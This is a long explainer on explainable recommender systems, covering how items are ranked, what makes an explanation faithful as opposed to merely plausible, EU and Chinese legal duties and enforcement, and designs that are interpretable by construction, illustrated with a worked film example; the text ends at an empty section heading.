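# Explainable Recommender Systems: Methods, Faithfulness to the Model, and Why Delivery Is Slow

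## How a recommender picks items and what it means to explain one

A recommender system is software that scores items, such as films, songs, products, news stories or posts, for a user and shows the highest-ranked ones. On most streaming services, online shops and social networks, the catalogue is too large to browse, so the recommender largely determines what a person sees. The computer scientist Elaine Rich built an early one, Grundy, in 1979, which asked people questions, sorted them into types of reader and suggested books to match. Later systems mostly learn from behaviour. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users liked, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Content-based filtering recommends items with properties similar to those of items the user already liked. Most services now combine the two.

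Explainable recommender systems give a reason for recommending an item. Researchers have worked on them since about 2000, and the most familiar example is the line "Because you watched ..." above a row of films. Such a line can be plausible, and even true, when it had nothing to do with why the system recommended the film. Judging the explanation therefore requires knowing what the system computed.

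### From the catalogue to the screen

Large services pick items in stages because a model that can order a short list well takes too much computation to run on the whole catalogue on every visit. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes the three usual stages. Candidate generation searches the catalogue, which can hold billions of items, and keeps a small subset. Ranking scores that subset with a heavier model, typically one that predicts clicks or viewing time. Re-ranking then changes the order to suit business aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

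*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes candidate generation as keeping every item whose similarity to the user passes some threshold, and as favouring recall over precision. This is deliberate, because ranking can still push down a poor item that gets through but cannot recover a good item that was left out.

A recommender's main input is usually the interaction history, the record of what a user has watched, bought, liked or skipped. Netflix says it also considers people with similar tastes, facts about each title such as genre, actors and release year, the time of day, the member's languages and devices, and how long the member spent on a title.

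X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes much of its code, which makes it the easiest large system to look into. In the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May, a transformer (the kind of neural network that language models use) takes a user's past engagement and estimates the probability of 15 actions for each candidate post. The actions include liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

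score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as blocking and reporting carry negative weights. Other steps lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or from muted accounts.

### A small example with films

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a user or an item. Matrix factorization is a simple and still competitive way to obtain embeddings. In a film recommender, for example, the data form a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a mark wherever a user watched a film. Most cells are empty. Training fits a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a user's list and a film's list (the sum of their position-by-position products) comes close to the marks in the table. The dot products for the empty cells then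 serve as predictions.

In one variant, the model builds the user's embedding directly from the history instead of storing separate numbers for the user. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant in its experiments. Suppose each film's embedding has two numbers, a user has watched films A, B, C and D, and the model adds up the embeddings of those films. The candidates are film T and its rival R.

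| | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A (watched) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Film B (watched) | 0.2 | 1.0 | |
| Film C (watched) | −0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Film D (watched) | 0.4 | −0.2 | |
| User (A + B + C + D) | 1.0 | 1.2 | |
| Film T (candidate) | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Film R (candidate) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

T scores 1.0 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3.4 and R scores 1.0 × 2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 2.6, so the system shows T.

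Training sets the two numbers to whatever values fit the table, and nobody decides what they mean. The first may correspond to something like humour, or to nothing a person could name. Real embeddings are much longer. Even the miniature demonstration model X ships with its code uses embeddings of 256 numbers.

Neural recommenders replace the plain sum and dot product with layers of nonlinear functions, so one film's effect on a score can depend on which other films are in the history. Recommenders that run on a language model, which is trained to predict text, can take the history as text and compute the ranking inside a very large network, where no single step adds up four film vectors.

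### What "why am I seeing this?" can ask

In August 2026 X released a much larger share of its code. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, listed "Why am I seeing this post?" among the questions the public should be able to answer for itself. The question has several meanings, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

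Someone may want to know why T scored 3.4. The first number contributed 1.0 and the second 2.4, and the 3.4 can also be divided among the four films in the history. In larger models, the films a user did not watch matter too. Barkan and colleagues point out that modern recommenders treat both the presence and the absence of an interaction as a signal.

Explaining why T came first means comparing it with R, because the question is about rank. R leads by 1.0 on the first number and T leads by 1.8 on the second, so T wins by 0.8. If a new film with a score of 4 joined the catalogue, T would still score 3.4 but would no longer be first. X's ranking model deliberately scores each post without access to the other candidates, so the score doesn't depend on them. The rule about repeated authors can then make the score depend on other posts, since a post can lose points when its author has others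 among the candidates.

Other causes lie outside the model. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces one reply through the code that X released in 2025. The reply's author has X's paid verification badge, and the viewer does not follow that author. One of about 35 sources must first retrieve the reply into a pool of about 1,700 candidates. A fixed rule drops it if it is more than 48 hours old. A model that X did not release then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system computes a weighted sum of those predictions. At the default settings, the system multiplies this score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the score. Filters that rely on labels from Grok, X's language model, may still remove the reply before the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

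One such factor is enough to change the outcome in the film example. Multiplying T's 3.4 by 0.75 gives 2.55, just under R's 2.6, so the user sees R even though neither their taste nor the model has changed. An explanation of R that mentions only the user's history would omit the factor that made the difference. The explanation methods that Barkan and colleagues compare all work on the recommender model alone, so none of them would detect it.

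Outsiders also cannot see all of X's recommender. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where X's running code depends on something missing from the 2025 release, including the ranking model and the real values of its 30 weights, all of which default to zero in the public code. The August 2026 release includes the parameters that weigh the different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, though X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

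The company's goal also enters the calculation, through the weights. In the 2023 release, according to one analyst's reading cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found that X's feed mistakes outrage for interest. A user who asks why a feed is full of quarrels probably does not want a breakdown of one score. "The model predicted that you would reply" could accurately explain a post's score without telling the user whether the reply was likely to be angry or who decided that replies should count so much.

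### Faithful, plausible and factually consistent

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it for a particular input, so a faithful explanation of T's score for one user may be wrong for another. Some papers, including the one by Barkan and colleagues, call this property fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Factual consistency is whether the statements in an explanation are true of the user and the item.

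Suppose films D and T have the same director, and the recommender gives the explanation "We suggest T because you watched D, by the same director." The explanation is factually consistent, since the user did watch D and the director is the same, and most people would find it plausible. But it is unfaithful, because D adds 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0 to the score of T. If D were removed from the history, T would still score 3.4 and still beat R.

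An explanation can also be faithful to the model but unconvincing. "We suggest T because you watched B" is faithful if B contributes most to T's score, but it will convince few users if B is a documentary about beekeeping and T is a courtroom drama. If the explanation also said that B won an Oscar when it won nothing, it would still identify the right film but would be factually inconsistent.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce reasons for a model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles human reasons but does nothing to tie that text to the decisions. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences. *Faithfulness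 vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes a similar complaint about language models that explain their own outputs, and attributes the emphasis on plausibility to how developers train them.

Recommendation has its own version of this problem, because many systems learn to write explanations from customer reviews. Reviews report how people felt about an item, but an explanation should name what in the user's history or in the item influenced the recommendation. *FIRE* (2025) collects examples of the output, one of which is, in full, "this is a great movie".

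Reviews can at least serve to check facts. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) used a language model to break Amazon reviews into single statements, such as "the sweater's material feels cheap". They treated each review as the record of what the user thought of the item and checked explanations from six systems against it. The reviews supported between 4.38% and 32.88% of the generated statements, depending on the system and product category. The same explanations scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The factual test is strict, since a statement can be true of a sweater even if the reviewer never mentioned it, so the share of false statements is probably lower than these figures suggest. The gap between the two measures is still large enough to show that fluency is not evidence of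 truth.

*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) singles out explanations that state a true fact about the item but contradict the user's preferences. For example, a system might praise T for its three-hour length to someone who avoids long films. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), whose system generates explanations to make predictions more accurate, points out that a useful explanation need not be faithful.

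One accepted test of faithfulness checks whether the inputs an explanation names are enough to support the model's output, and another checks how far the output falls without those inputs. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general definition of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that whoever runs a test has to justify those choices for the setting.

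### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

A model is interpretable by design when people can read its own computation as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is worked out afterwards, for a model that was not designed to be read that way. The film example is a borderline case because its arithmetic is simple enough to follow exactly, but its two numbers have no assigned meanings. If the designers had defined the first number as humour and the second as suspense, "2.4 of T's 3.4 points came from suspense" would be the model's own computation in words.

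Most of the methods that Barkan and colleagues test are post-hoc. LIME-RS, for instance, alters a user's history in many small ways, records the recommender's resulting scores, fits a simple linear model to them and takes its reasons from that model. Because those reasons describe the linear model, someone has to check them against the recommender. A model that is interpretable by design largely avoids this problem for its own score, although a later re-ranking rule can still change the order that the score produced.

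Most research on explaining recommendations has studied whether explanations persuade and satisfy users. As a result, some 25 years after that research began, Barkan and colleagues still describe fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches the computation behind a recommendation, as underexplored. The main question about explainable recommenders is therefore how faithful their explanations are, and why high fidelity is taking so long to achieve.

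## Deciding who the explanation is for and what the law requires

Before choosing a method, anyone explaining a recommender's output needs to decide who will read the explanation and what that reader should be able to do with it. A breakdown of film T's score can match the model exactly but not help a viewer who wants to stop seeing courtroom dramas. The purpose also matters for testing. Shanklin and colleagues showed that some choices in a faithfulness test have to be justified for the setting, which is hard to do without a stated purpose.

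### Four kinds of reader

Users mostly want to decide whether an item is worth their time or to change what the system shows next. Facts about the item may be enough to help them decide. To change the feed, they need to know which part of their history led to the recommendation and have a control that acts on it.

An engineer wants to find a fault. When the factor of 0.75 put R above T, an engineer would need to know which source retrieved each film, what score the model gave it and how later rules changed that score. Engineers can also work with quantities that have no name, so "the first number contributed 1.0" is a usable clue in a debugging tool, though it would be useless on a home screen.

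Sellers and creators want to know why their item ranks low and what they could legitimately change. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ranking rules in the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation were written purely to protect these business users, whereas the EU's later rules on recommenders mainly protect consumers. Sellers are also the readers most likely to exploit a detailed explanation, so the 2019 regulation lets platforms withhold information that would help someone deceive consumers by manipulating search results.

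Regulators have to judge a system's effect on millions of people, and an explanation of one recommendation gives them almost no help with that. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that disclosure to oversight bodies matters most because only they can see risks in the aggregate. The EU's largest platforms must give regulators and approved researchers access to data and pay for a yearly outside audit, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

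### Seven aims, and how they conflict

Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff listed seven aims of explanations in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007), and researchers still use their list. Each of the invented lines about film T below serves one aim.

| Aim | What the explanation should achieve | A line about film T |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "T ranks first mainly because you watched B" |
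| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "We think you like slow dramas. Change this" |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | "We are unsure about this one" |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Three hours long, mostly set in one room" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Nine in ten viewers like you loved it" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Like A, but an hour longer" |
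| Satisfaction | Make the system pleasant to use | "Your courtroom drama for Friday night" |

Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict most plainly. Persuasiveness is commonly measured by how much the explanation changes the expected rating, and effectiveness by the gap between the expected rating and the rating after watching. Suppose a viewer looks at T's poster and expects to rate T 3 out of 5, but would give it 2 after watching. The line about nine in ten viewers raises the expected rating to 4.5, a change of +1.5 that leaves a gap of 2.5. The line about the single room lowers it to 2.5, a change of −0.5 that leaves a gap of only 0.5. A team that counts how many people press play would pick the first line, which misleads viewers even if every word of it is true.

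The aims also require different degrees of faithfulness. Transparency requires it by definition, and scrutability requires it in practice, because a user who corrects a reason that had no influence on the score will see no change. An explanation can be effective without being faithful, as long as its facts about the film are accurate, and it can be persuasive even if it is neither faithful nor accurate.

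### What the EU requires of platforms

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, adds that the criteria should cover cases where the platform orders information by profiling users and their online behaviour.

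The parameters must "explain why certain information is suggested", but one general page can satisfy Article 27 without giving a reason for each item, because terms and conditions are the same for everybody. Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and ratings as examples of parameters. A page listing those four would apply equally to R and T, so a viewer could not learn from it why T came first. The article also does not require numerical weights.

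The same law is stricter about advertisements. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, explain that Article 26 requires a platform to identify each advertisement and disclose who paid for it, the main parameters used to target it at the viewer and how to change them. The duty covers only promotion that the platform itself is paid for. The researchers ran three pairs of sock-puppet accounts (automated accounts that researchers control), each with one minor and one adult, on TikTok for ten days and collected 7,095 videos. They detected no profiling in the formal advertisements shown to the minors' accounts, but other commercial videos matched the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal advertisements matched the adults'. In this small sample, the DSA did not require the platform to give a reason for showing the most closely personalised commercial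 videos.

Article 38, also on Prighter's site, adds that very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one option that does not use profiling for each of their recommenders. It does not require an explanation, but the alternative feed is usually easy to explain, since "newest first, from accounts you follow" describes the whole computation. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or at least to lift this obligation, and the court dismissed the action in November 2025.

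Article 27 applies only to online platforms, which store and publish what their users supply, and Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. A film service that licenses its catalogue, as Netflix mostly does, is not an online platform or a search engine, so neither article applies to it.

### When one person can demand a reason

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes much closer to requiring a reason in each case, but it covers far fewer cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether that amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which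 is not legally binding.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice decided that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave out a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the customer unable to pay for the contract, so the explanation was unfaithful.

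The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's data. The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The difficulty of the computation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that a national court could accept an account of how much a change in the personal data would have changed the result.

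Researchers call that a counterfactual explanation, meaning a smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In the film example, dropping film B from the history cuts T's score to 1.2 and R's to 1.7, so "without B, we would have shown you R" is a faithful counterfactual and is short enough to print under a poster.

Checking such a statement is harder. An expert for the Vienna court had wanted the company to hand over the formula, the customer's value on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after. The Court did not adopt those demands. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case, and Austria cannot keep its rule that generally put trade secrets first. The customer has a right to a faithful explanation but may depend on a regulator or court to check it.

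These rules don't cover most recommendations, because seeing one item instead of another has no legal effect and is hardly comparable to losing a phone contract. They may apply to recommenders of jobs, loans or housing. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A tool that ranks job applicants for an employer who interviews only the top five could plausibly meet that test.

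Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a similar right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision. It covers only significant decisions based on high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the right. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to that list, but the final text left them out. Article 86 therefore does not cover ordinary feed, shop or film recommenders, though it does cover software that targets job advertisements or filters applications. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the high-risk classification of Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and Article 86 would cover no systems until that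 classification took effect.

### China's rules of 2022

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to providers of any size. Providers must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and main workings. Like Article 27, the rules allow a general description, but they require more user control than Article 27 does. Every provider must offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and must let users choose or delete the tags that describe them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the provider must also explain it.

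The duty on tags comes close to a legal requirement of scrutability, but its value depends on the model. If a service ranks by embeddings learned from behaviour, it could let someone delete the tag "beekeeping" and still recommend beekeeping, because the history that shaped the embedding remains.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A campaign group, not a regulator, brought the case that has most directly changed a recommender's interface. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed every time they reopened the app. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design* that the Amsterdam District Court found a breach of Articles 27(3) and 38 on 2 October and ordered Meta to keep each user's choice. Meta said the work would take six to twelve months and completed most of it by 6 January. On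 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had dropped its objections to the finding of a breach, although it intends to contest the finding in full proceedings. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands.

Other complaints make the same kind of argument. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bits of Freedom and allied groups complained about Meta to the Irish regulator in April 2025. In March 2026 the digital-rights network EDRi filed a complaint against YouTube under Articles 27(3) and 38. All of these complaints concern the option to leave a profiled feed, so a platform could lose every one of them without having to explain its recommendations any better.

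The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has dealt more directly with explanations in two cases, both involving shopping platforms. In June 2025 it made a set of commitments by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* lists the transparency of AliExpress's recommender among them. AliExpress agreed to provide plain-language information on how it recommends products. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that this is too vague to measure and that AliExpress should disclose its input data and weights. Those details would help an auditor but would be of little use to most shoppers, so the objection is partly about who the explanation is for. The second case, against Shein, opened in February 2026.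 The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main parameters of Shein's recommender as one of three subjects. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reported that Shein had not been fined as of July.

The Commission's fines under the DSA have not been about explaining recommendations. InSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports 20 preliminary findings of a breach and three fines: €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for the marketplace Temu and €120 million for X. The AliExpress and Temu fines concerned illegal products, and AliExpress's rested partly on its failure to consider how recommendations could make such products more visible. X's fine concerned its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

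In November 2026 the European Commission turned to TikTok's main feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a case about risk assessment and mitigation. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The change would also make the feed easier to explain, because people know what they have asked for but seldom know how long they watched a clip.

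Teams building explanations can't expect much guidance from regulators yet. Fabbri found in July 2026 that the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3), which covers user options, and was still buying in expertise on how people use such controls.

### Writing the purpose down

A single page, written before anyone picks a method, is enough:

1. Name one reader and the place where they will meet the explanation. If engineers and users both need one, write two pages.
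2. Describe what the reader should be able to do afterwards, as an action that someone could observe.
3. Choose a main aim from the seven, and name the aim that gives way when the two conflict.
4. State the question: why the item got its score, why it beat its rivals, which rule outside the model intervened, or why the company chose those weights.
5. List the legal duties. They depend on whether the service publishes what users supply, how many people in the EU use it, whether it operates in China, and whether its output can cost someone a job, a loan or a contract.
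6. Write down an observation that would prove the explanation wrong.

For the film service, the page might name a viewer on the home screen who wants fewer films like T and should be able to remove whatever caused T to be recommended. It would rank scrutability above persuasiveness. The explanation should give the reason T ranked above R, and it is wrong if T still comes first after the viewer deletes the film it names. An explanation that names B passes this test, but one that names D fails, even though D shares T's director and sounds better.

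## Building a recommender whose reasons can be read directly

The film service tests an explanation by having the viewer delete the film it names. To get reasons that pass this test, the service can either explain an existing model or build one that is interpretable by design.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known argument for building models whose reasons can be read directly. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain such a model by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that if the second model always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the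 explanations are wrong, and a reader who cannot tell which tenth has no reason to trust any of them.

Even near-perfect agreement on outputs would not show that an imitation model uses the same inputs as the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, if most of the film service's users who watched D had also watched B, an imitation model could learn that viewers of D get T. It would nearly always predict the recommendation correctly, but its explanation would name D, which adds nothing to T's score.

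Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, named features. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

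One policy proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this proposal with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

The dilemma is strongest against a second model that is supposed to stand in for the whole of the first, and weaker against an explanation of one output. "Without B, we would have shown you R" is exactly true of the film model, but that sentence could not replace the model. The service can also check such a sentence by rerunning the model without B, and withhold it if it is false. Rudin considers such counterfactuals insufficient because the smallest change differs from person to person, and because a judge may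 know relevant facts that the database lacks. Both objections matter a great deal for parole and much less for a film. However, a viewer cannot rerun the model and has to trust the service's check.

Rudin limits the argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, so it applies to recommenders that rank job applicants or loans and to engineers looking for a fault, but only indirectly to viewers browsing a home screen. In 2018 Rudin also complained that nobody knew whether the GDPR required explanations to be faithful. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment has since largely settled that question, but it requires an explanation of the model, not a readable model.

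### Neighbours and rules

The line "Because you watched B" comes naturally from an item-to-item neighbour model. The system stores a similarity for each pair of films and scores a candidate by adding up its similarities to the films in the history:

score of T = Σ (similarity between T and each watched film)

The film model from the first section already has this form. T's score of 3.4 is the sum of 1.1 from A, 2.2 from B, 0.1 from C and 0 from D. The service can name B as the reason because B contributes the most.

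The list of films is readable, but the similarity of 2.2 is not, because it comes from unnamed numbers in the two films' embeddings (0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 2). A system can avoid this by computing similarities from counts. Suppose 400 people watched B, 100 watched T and 60 watched both. The cosine, a common formula, divides the overlap by the square root of the product of the two audiences, giving 60 / √(400 × 100) = 0.3. The viewer could then read "60 of the 100 people who watched T also watched B", which doesn't depend on any embeddings. The counts still wouldn't explain why those people liked both films.

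Long histories cause a different problem. B supplies well over half of T's score when the history has four films, but with a thousand films the largest term may be only a few per cent of the total. "Because you watched B" is then true but omits nearly all of what produced the score.

A neighbour model also cannot express a taste that depends on a combination of films. Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, built a model that can. Each of its rules joins some films with AND or OR and may include a film the user has not watched. A rule is either true or false for a given user, and every true rule adds a fixed weight, positive or negative, to each candidate's score. One user in their data had watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. Two rules recommended *The Green Mile*:

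- The user watched all three of those films (+0.87).
- The user watched at least one of *Shawshank*, *The Godfather*, *Schindler's List* and *Goodfellas* (+0.72).

Together they contribute 1.59, and the model then adds a constant for the film. Every part of that calculation is visible, so in principle the whole model is readable.

A rule-based recommender can be too large to read in full. On a dataset of 3,706 films, accuracy peaked at 2,000 rules. Each rule has two weights per film, one that determines whether the rule mentions the film and one that sets the film's effect on the score, so the model has about 15 million weights. Nobody will read them all, but an engineer can read the rules that were true for one user. If two were true, the explanation fits on a phone screen. If 300 were true, someone has to choose which to show, and that choice can mislead.

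### Named product aspects

Another approach gives names to the numbers themselves. Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced the explicit factor model in *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014), and Zhang's thesis, *Explainable Recommendation* (2017), sets out the details. It works in four steps:

1. A program reads customer reviews and extracts an aspect, an opinion word and whether the opinion is good or bad, such as "price, high, negative". Reviews on Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and other businesses, gave 96 aspects, and human judges accepted about 93% of them.
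2. The program fills in two tables. One records how much attention each user pays to each aspect, and the other how well each item does on it.
3. Training completes the gaps in both tables together with the table of ratings.
4. To score an item, the model takes the aspects the user cares about most, multiplies attention by quality for each and adds up the results. It then mixes that sum, scaled, with an ordinary predicted rating. In Zhang's experiments the mix that ranked best was 85% aspects and 15% predicted rating.

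The user sees a templated sentence, roughly "You may be interested in [aspect], and this product does well on it". The model can also recommend against an item that does badly on an aspect the user cares about.

The aspect part of the score is readable, but the template may not name the aspect that contributed most to it. Suppose a viewer's attention is 5 for acting and 2 for music, and T's quality is 4 for acting and 5 for music. Acting contributes 5 × 4 = 20 and music 2 × 5 = 10. The template names whichever of the viewer's main aspects T does best on, so the viewer reads about music, although acting contributed twice as much. Naming the aspect with the largest product would fix this without reducing accuracy.

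Two other parts stay opaque. The predicted rating depends partly on hidden factors, which have no names. And when a viewer has never mentioned music in a review, the model estimates the 2 for music from learned factors. Zhang's ranking experiments used 25 learned factors for about 100 aspects, so the factors cannot match the aspects one to one.

The model includes hidden factors because it is less accurate without them. Zhang fixed the total at 100 factors and varied the share tied to aspects. Predictions were best when that share was between about 30% and 80% and got worse above that range, which Zhang attributes to users caring about things that no list of aspects captures. Within the range, the model beat several standard matrix methods, and on Yelp it ranked items up to 12.3% better than the best of the other methods. Most of those methods learned only from ratings, so some of the gain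 probably comes from the reviews rather than the readable design.

The explanations may also be fragile. *Stability of Explainable Recommendation* (2024) found that random noise was enough to make this model's explanations much worse. More recent work has looked for matrix models that need no hidden factors. *From latent factors to language* (2025) uses one whose behaviour people can follow mathematically, then has a language model describe its structure in sentences. That last step can introduce errors.

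### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for example from film D to its director and from that director to film T. A path-finding recommender starts at the user and follows such links until it reaches an item to recommend. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of PGPR, which learns to choose paths by reinforcement learning. At each stop, a neural network scores the available links and the system follows one. During training, the system tries paths and is rewarded for those that end at items the user is likely to want.

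The user sees the walk as a sentence: "You watched D, and its director also made T." That sentence was unfaithful in the film model, where D added nothing to T's score, but it can be faithful in a path-finding recommender, which may have reached T by going through D. A viewer who sees only the sentence cannot tell whether it is faithful.

We can read the facts on the path, but not why the network chose that path. D also has links to its composer, actors and genre, and the network preferred the director because of its learned weights. In MKRLN, a system that *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) describes, an attention mechanism (a learned weighting of the options) filters the neighbours at every hop, so each hop involves an unreadable decision. The survey credits such paths with a "causal character", which seems too generous. If the viewer deletes D, the system may reach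 T through B's composer and still rank it first. The explanation would then fail the film service's test, even though the system did take the path through D.

The same survey also lists the cost of building the graph as a drawback, along with poor results where structured facts are scarce. Films have well-kept records of directors and casts, but a video uploaded an hour ago has almost none.

### A text profile the user can edit

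A language model can replace the user's embedding with a paragraph of ordinary text. *SteerEval* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model writes a description of the user's tastes from their history or reviews, and a second step turns that text into recommendations. A user who reads "You like slow crime dramas and dislike long war films" could delete the second half. This design is the most promising one here for scrutability, because the user corrects the same text that the recommender takes as input.

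Only the text is readable. Nobody can trace how a language model wrote it or how a neural network turns it into a score. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which how well users thought a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how good the recommendations were.

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested whether the text of a user's profile affects predicted ratings in the way it appears to. They rebuilt a 2024 system that predicts star ratings from a profile and an item's title, and in some tests they added the item's description. They then edited a profile to describe a fan of crime and mystery thrillers instead of someone who likes romantic comedies, and scored 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime, before and after the change.

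Predicted ratings rose by 0.059 stars for romance, 0.066 for action and 0.086 for crime, and the differences between genres were too small to distinguish from chance. Crime films rose an average of 3.9 places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The profile accounted for nearly half of the variation in predicted ratings, but it acted mostly like a setting for how generous the user is, moving every film up or down together. As a result, a viewer who rewrote their profile to get rid of romantic comedies would still have seen them.

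Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to the training objective, not the text. The system learned to predict the star ratings people gave to items they had already chosen, so it never had to learn what a person would choose. In a further test, each method ranked one item a user had picked among 99 the user had never touched. Random guessing puts the chosen item at the 50th percentile on average. The text-profile system reached the 54th with titles, but did no better than chance when it also had descriptions. A list of the most popular items, the same for every user, reached the 70th, and a matrix factorization trained to rank reached the 81st. Training a profile recommender to rank might therefore produce a profile that works. The experiment shows that a readable input doesn't guarantee control, which a team can check quickly by editing the profile and seeing whether the order changes.

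### What readability costs in accuracy

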